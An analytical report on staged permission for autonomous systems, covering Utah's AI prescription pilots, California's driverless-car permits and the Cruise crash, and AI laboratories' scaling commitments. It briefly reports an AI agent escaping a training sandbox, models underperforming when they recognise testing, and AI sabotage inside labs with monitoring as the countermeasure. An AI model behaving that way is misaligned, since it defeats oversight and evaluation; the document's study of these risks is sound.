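Two US states have used staged permission for autonomous systems that can injure people. Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicine in pilots, and physicians check the prescriptions less as the pilots advance. California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for putting them into service. Neither state ran a controlled trial, so nobody can say whether the stages prevented any injuries. In both states, a public body grants permission but a company holds most of the evidence. A shop that buys its refund agent from a supplier is in roughly the same position as the public body.

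### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax state rules for companies testing AI products. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes eight steps, including a long proposal that outside clinicians and technical experts review, a demonstration where the office can try to make the product fail, and finally a signed contract. The agency that regulates the industry, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

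Doctronic, a health technology company, signed the first clinical contract in October 2025. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is signed despite being titled a draft, waives certain licensing and telehealth rules for 12 months. Doctronic's AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system then looks for a newer prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and either recommends renewal or passes the request to a physician.

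The safety plan attached to the agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy | Share of eligible requests the AI approves; agreement between the AI and physicians; share of renewals transmitted successfully |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
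| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

According to the office's FAQ, a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it advances, and missing a benchmark stops the advance. But the plan Doctronic signed sets no pass mark for any of these benchmarks, so it is consistent with a required rate of either 85% or 99%. In practice, promotion depends on the office's judgment, since it must approve the move to phase 2. The first benchmark is also a poor guide to safety, because a system that approved every request would score perfectly on it.

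The plan doesn't specify any result that would send Doctronic back a phase. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if that plan isn't good enough. Either party can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection from the ordinary licensing rules. Losing that protection is a legal threat, unlike the shop's payment system, which blocks the forbidden refund itself. Pharmacists provide a partial barrier, because the agreement requires Doctronic to label the AI's renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a physician.

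Doctronic must send the office monthly reports with the number of approvals and denials, how often physicians agreed, a random selection of cases, and complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. A patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a local hospital might never tell Doctronic, so an absence of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### The first 250

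*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes physician review for the first 250 patients, but MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes it for the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement supports the first account, with 250 patients in total across all drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the office's FAQ, which doesn't date the change.

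The new rule is much better. Under the old one, if a tenth of the renewals had been for blood thinners, Doctronic could have started renewing blood thinners by itself after physicians had checked about 25 of them. Even with no errors in those 25, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 12% by the rule of three. After 250 error-free renewals in the group, the bound is 1.2%. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if the groups match these classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list has advanced, and less common kinds of drug will take longest.

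A group can still contain drugs with very different risks. Doctronic's original list grouped flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, with common blood pressure tablets. The state has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines. For a few dangerous drugs, removing the permission is simpler than collecting a separate record for each.

### The first five months

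The system went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The state published five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the percentages, which the table converts into numbers per 1,000 requests.

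| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the AI's caution | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was overly cautious | 87 |

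The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI on only about 86% of its recommendations.

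Utah now expects companies in its relief process to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of how often physicians disagree with each other. The second rate would provide the baseline that the 97% figure lacks.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. A more basic limit is that they relied on information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, or a patient didn't mention a drug from another clinic, the physician could make the same mistake as the AI and approve the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, which would let a reviewer check the information the AI had gathered.

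The results for cautious decisions are easier to interpret. About 87 requests in 1,000 went to a physician unnecessarily, which takes extra time but is unlikely to lead to a harmful prescription. TechTarget reports that the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and saw no urgent need to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the old results will be weaker evidence about the new settings, because the AI will approve cases it used to hand over. According to MedBound Times, the company charges $4 per refill, so it has a commercial reason to want a higher approval rate.

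About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had posted a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to the note, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI as minor-to-moderate risks at most. But outside testers who tried to abuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had little evidence yet about benefits because it had put off most work on measuring them until safety was better established.

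### The dispute over suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

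The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies behind the agreement wrote that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. Medical specialists had reviewed it before launch, and the state could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. The agency heads invited the Board to examine the results and comment on future proposals.

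This was a fair answer about phase 1, provided the physicians read what they approved. It didn't address the later phases, where the Board's objection matters more. The American College of Physicians made the same argument in a letter to the Board's chair, saying that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. A physician's agreement with a renewal doesn't show that the patient did well on the drug, and average agreement may hide a small group of patients for whom the AI is dangerous.

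Doctronic's best counterargument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no patient contact or after asking a standard set of questions. If so, a system that questions every patient may be safer than ordinary practice even if it makes mistakes. Some patients would also go without their medicine if the system weren't available. But nobody has published an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah to compare with the AI's. The state could obtain one by mixing clinicians' renewals into the cases reviewers check and hiding whether a clinician or the AI made each decision.

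The dispute was also about who should grant permission. The office is legally required both to protect the public and to foster innovation, so it's reasonable to want someone who isn't required to foster innovation to examine its decisions. The state has since formed a working group with the Board, which now comments on new proposals. The Stanford researcher Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, sees a further risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

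The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically prohibits AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's waiver covers only state law, so the FDA could still end the pilot, whatever its results.

Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase 1 about seven months after the partnership began. The FAQ, which also covers the later Nolla pilot, still describes phase 2 as needing the office's approval. Doctronic therefore probably spent most or all of its first 12 months in phase 1. That term ended in October 2026, and the agreement required the office's approval for any extension. The slow promotion is a good sign that the state didn't treat the phases as a timetable. It also means the published results come entirely from renewals a physician had to approve, so they don't directly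 show how the system performs without that approval.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne as well as refills. The task is broader than Doctronic's because the system must assess the patient's condition and choose a treatment, but the possible harm is smaller. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system serves only adults, excludes severe acne and can select only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

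For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. Daily review is a sensible check on an acne cream, since a poor choice will rarely do much damage overnight, but it would be far less reassuring for a drug that could cause a dangerous reaction with the first dose.

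Nolla signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) under its corporate name, Magic Health. The agreement improves on Doctronic's in some ways. Its 12 months start when the product becomes available, whereas Doctronic's started at signing, about two months before the first patients. It also provides for Nolla to share data with outside auditors vetted by the state, and forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Mello had criticised the Doctronic contract for being unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors hurt patients.

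### What a few hundred reviews can show

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases. If the disagreement rate is about 4%, physicians would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Four objections in 100 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 1% to 10%. Reviewing 100 prescriptions is therefore enough to detect a system that often chooses the wrong treatment, but not to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

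Serious harm is much harder to rule out. Suppose that one prescription in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient, and that physicians would recognise every such case. The table shows how likely each review period is to contain no such cases, counting one prescription per patient.

| Reviews completed | Upper bound if none would cause serious harm | Chance of seeing no such case if the true rate is one in 1,000 |
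|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase 1, as signed) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 600 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.5% | 55% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's phases 1 and 2, as signed) | 0.24% | 29% |

The figure for Nolla's two stages assumes that the second stage's 500 patients are in addition to the first 100. If the 500 include the first 100, physicians will have completed 500 reviews, and the bound is 0.6%.

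Reviewing a sample of renewals afterwards adds evidence slowly. If Doctronic reached phase 3 and handled 1,000 renewals a month, a rate of one dangerous renewal in 1,000 would mean one a month. A reviewer checking 5% to 10% of renewals would come across one every 10 to 20 months, which could be longer than the original agreement lasted. Patients may complain sooner, and pharmacists may catch some cases. Utah could also test the system on invented patients with dangerous drug combinations.

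Doctronic had some evidence before launch. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, conducted by researchers who included the company's two founders. Doctronic's AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. These results suggest general medical competence, but urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while someone renewing a drug may feel fine and have a problem that only a blood test would show.

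### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for autonomous cars. The first allows a company to test with a trained driver in the car, ready to take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third, a deployment permit, allows the company to offer its cars to the public. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge fares.

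The DMV introduced the two driverless permits in 2018. Under those rules, a company decides when it is ready to apply for the next permit and supplies the evidence itself. To test without a driver, it must certify that it has tested its cars under controlled conditions resembling the places where they will drive, and that it reasonably believes they are safe there. It also needs a remote link to the car, insurance, and a plan for police and firefighters dealing with a driverless car. The DMV examines the application, but the 2018 rules do not set a crash rate that a company must meet.

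Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed through all three stages by 2021. On 10 August 2023, the Commission let it charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. This quick, partial demotion reduced the possible harm without ending the service.

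On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but the car's software had not recognised that she was underneath. The shop's agent could likewise cause harm by how it responds to an unfamiliar case, for example by cancelling the customer's order.

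The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and posed an unreasonable risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed it at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

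A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees had relied on the video to reveal the dragging and hadn't mentioned it to the officials. Even on this account, the regulator left the meeting without learning about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

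Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension moved the company back to the first stage. It covered the whole fleet, which made sense because every car ran the same software. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they behaved after a collision. The cars' record on earlier journeys couldn't have revealed this fault unless they had already been in a similar crash.

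California still uses the three stages. A revision the DMV proposed in 2025 would require a minimum number of test miles before a company advances to the next stage. This would stop a company from advancing with almost no experience, but mileage alone, like a young driver's time served, doesn't demonstrate a low crash rate. A law in effect since July 2026 also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices give the DMV evidence that doesn't come from the company.

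### Data, promotion and withdrawal

| | Doctronic | Nolla | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The company, which reports monthly; the state has begun its own review | The company, which can share data with auditors vetted by the state | The company, which had to report collisions |
| What triggers promotion | 250 prescriptions in a drug group, results on benchmarks with no pass mark in the signed plan, and state approval | Patient counts of 100 and then 500, under a state policy of advancing on evidence | An application with the company's own safety certification, and state approval |
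| How quickly permission was cut | The state refused a suspension within a day, and later removed two drugs | The pilot began only in October 2026 | A smaller fleet one day after one crash; suspension 22 days after another |

California withdrew permission and Utah didn't, but the two regulators faced different evidence, so this doesn't show that California was stricter. California's DMV was responding to a pedestrian's serious injury and no longer trusted the company. Utah's Board objected to the design of a pilot in which physicians still approved everything and nobody had reported serious harm. Utah hasn't yet had to decide what to do after a serious injury, and its agreement with Doctronic leaves that decision to officials.

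For the first 11 of the 22 days in California, the DMV lacked the full video, and for the remaining 11 it had the video but hadn't yet acted. Better access to data could have shortened the first period, and a rule set in advance could have shortened the second. Such a rule might have suspended driverless operation after any crash in which a car moves with a person trapped beneath it, until the company found the cause.

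The misrepresentation finding also gave the DMV a reason to act that didn't depend on a crash rate. Anyone who grants permission based on a company's records can't interpret even a good record once the company has left out something important. The shop could write a similar rule into its contract with the agent's supplier. If the supplier doesn't hand over the complete log of a disputed refund within a day, the agent goes back to drafting until the shop receives the log, however low the agent's measured error rate.

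## Scaling commitments of AI laboratories

Utah and California set conditions for companies that want to give their systems more autonomy, and some of the largest AI developers have set conditions for themselves. In a *scaling commitment*, a developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, it will put specified safeguards in place before continuing training or release. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon without filters that block such help and security that prevents theft of the model.

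A scaling commitment, like the shop's rule for its refund agent, makes permission depend on repeated measurement. But it restricts the developer rather than the agent, and the restrictions depend on what a model can do, so a model that has never done anything wrong can still trigger them. The developer also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether it has kept its promise. This is as if the shop let the agent's supplier set the refund limit, recheck the refunds and report the error rate.

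Capability is a sensible trigger for safeguards against harms too severe for a track record to rule out, since those safeguards need to be ready before anyone first attempts to cause the harm. Capability is also harder to measure than conduct. The shop's reviewer can look up whether a parcel arrived within 30 days, but no record shows whether a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon. A model may also perform below its real ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

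### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, as Anthropic hoped to define them later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

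Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it dropped that promise. In October 2024, it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It also decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

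In May 2025, shortly before it first had to comply with its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have had good reasons for it, but it was editing a standard that it had to meet itself. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time that same month.

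The promise probably had some effect. In the post announcing its rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know what it would have built without the policy.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table compares the earlier commitments with the new ones.

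| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or deployment | Anthropic carries out its own plans and recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| When it must still delay | Whenever its safeguards fall short of the required level | When it clearly leads with a highly capable model and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its close competitors can show this and its own safeguards are weaker |
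| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls, mostly unwritten above ASL-3 | A strong argument that the risk is low, with no fixed list |
| Safety goals | Requirements | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |

The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

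The other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

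The new policy describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

These reasons support some changes better than others. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to assume, as Anthropic says it had been doing, that a model has crossed a threshold when it is unclear whether it has. The difficulty of building safeguards is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters most when they are hard to build. The case for dropping the pause depends mostly on the argument about competitors.

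Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment, but can't stop a release. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

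Later versions restored a little outside control. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the latest.

### A threshold crossed

The policy's threshold for AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, but they show how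 much judgment the measurement involves.

*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether it did. This is far better than a company checking itself in private, but METR had no power beyond disagreeing publicly, and Anthropic still decided when the condition applied.

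Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. The measures planned for that point include outside review, stronger tests of safeguards, and comprehensive logs of AI development, which software would search for suspicious conduct.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can therefore pause without a binding commitment, but it then decides when to pause, for how long, and what would justify resuming.

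### The critics' case

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics reply that competition was the reason for making the commitment, since a company has little need for a promise to do what already suits it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by laboratories worthless.

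On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February rewrite. In the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories. They range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they may not all object to the same thing.

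Anthropic can answer that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels, and published its reasons. That is better than quietly ignoring a rule. But the change confirms the critics' practical point that outsiders couldn't rely on the pause commitment to stay in place until it was needed.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability. OpenAI must test each new frontier model and retest existing ones after a significant change in how they are deployed. An internal advisory group reviews the results, and the company's leadership decides. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, the company regularly tests its strongest models for early signs of dangerous capabilities,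 and an internal body decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release.

Both companies decide for themselves when they need outside evaluators. Neither framework specifies a test result that would automatically take a released model out of service. Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer, because it committed the company to replacing a released model with a less capable one if it couldn't put even temporary safeguards in place, but Version 3.0 has no such rule.

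Before Anthropic did, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said that their commitments could depend on what other developers did. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

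### What the laboratories let their models do

Scaling commitments mostly concern what a company may build and sell. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the refund agent's levels. Anthropic writes that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and that it expects to gradually expand what AI systems may do on their own. It considers giving AI irrevocable power over important matters a much larger step, and wants to avoid it for now. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. But the passage on autonomy sets no error rate, number of checks or rule for demotion.

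The scaling policy covers one danger of model autonomy, that an AI system with wide access inside a company could sabotage the company's work. Anthropic recommends that developers limit such access, review the code their models write, and monitor what the models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The published figures would give outsiders some of the evidence that regular checks of an agent's work provide.

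Anthropic has also announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as a first step towards legal limits on AI that improves itself. The restriction ends after 14 days, whatever anyone has learned about the model by then.

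The delay is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the new promise slows the car to about 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable. His forecasting model suggests that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. These forecasts are uncertain, but they show why it is hard to judge a pause by its length without knowing which work it stops.

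### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a fine. However, developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a document separate from its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

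New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the maximum fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue.

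Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Yearly audits are still slow, because a company may release several new models between them.

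### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has shown it can remove a model from the market within days. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

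It is unclear what evidence, if any, officials relied on when they restored the models. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished the framework only in early August and declined to publish it. Officials therefore restored the models about a month before finishing the standard. Because the standard is unpublished, a developer can't know what it must do to keep its permission, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all developers the same way.

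Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration make this more serious. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, calls the arrangement arbitrary and suspects officials wanted to punish a company that had insisted on limits to military use of its models. But Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that by the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also awaiting government approval. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

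The withdrawal was enforced, which scaling commitments are not, but it lacked the stated condition that those commitments have. It would be similar if the shop blocked all the agent's refunds one Friday and restored them three weeks later without ever telling the supplier what had gone wrong or what had changed.

### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories continue building more capable AI but agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (*People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can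 still monitor what models do.

OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal therefore lacks a grantor and enforcement, two of the five parts of a conditional regime.

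It does suggest a measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, called pretraining. Before each word or fragment of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *n* fragments:

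loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 0.904 has a perplexity of about 2.5, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among two or three equally likely fragments. Lower values mean better predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

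Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. He also thought laboratories could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

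The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, so a limit based on loss would have treated the two models the same.

Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That could still be worth having, but capability would keep rising under the cap.

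Each laboratory also measures loss on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so two equally capable models could get different scores. A limit would make this worse, because a laboratory close to it would gain by choosing test material that its model predicts badly. A common test run by outside evaluators would remove much of this problem. Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators embedded in the laboratories, which the OpenAI essays don't mention.

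### Who can rewrite the condition

A condition binds only if the party that would lose from enforcing it can't rewrite it alone. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company has to agree. The shop has the same weakness if the head of customer service can raise the demotion limit from two wrong refunds to five in the same week that the reviewer finds three. To prevent this, the shop could require the finance department to approve changes to the limit, as well as to the definition of an error, and make any looser rule wait a month before taking effect.

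For AI laboratories, the outside party would probably have to be a government. Amodei proposes a law under which government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block any release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants such decisions to follow a well-defined procedure, unlike the June order. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions because no one can measure the risks well, but he prefers disputes to letting companies judge their own work.

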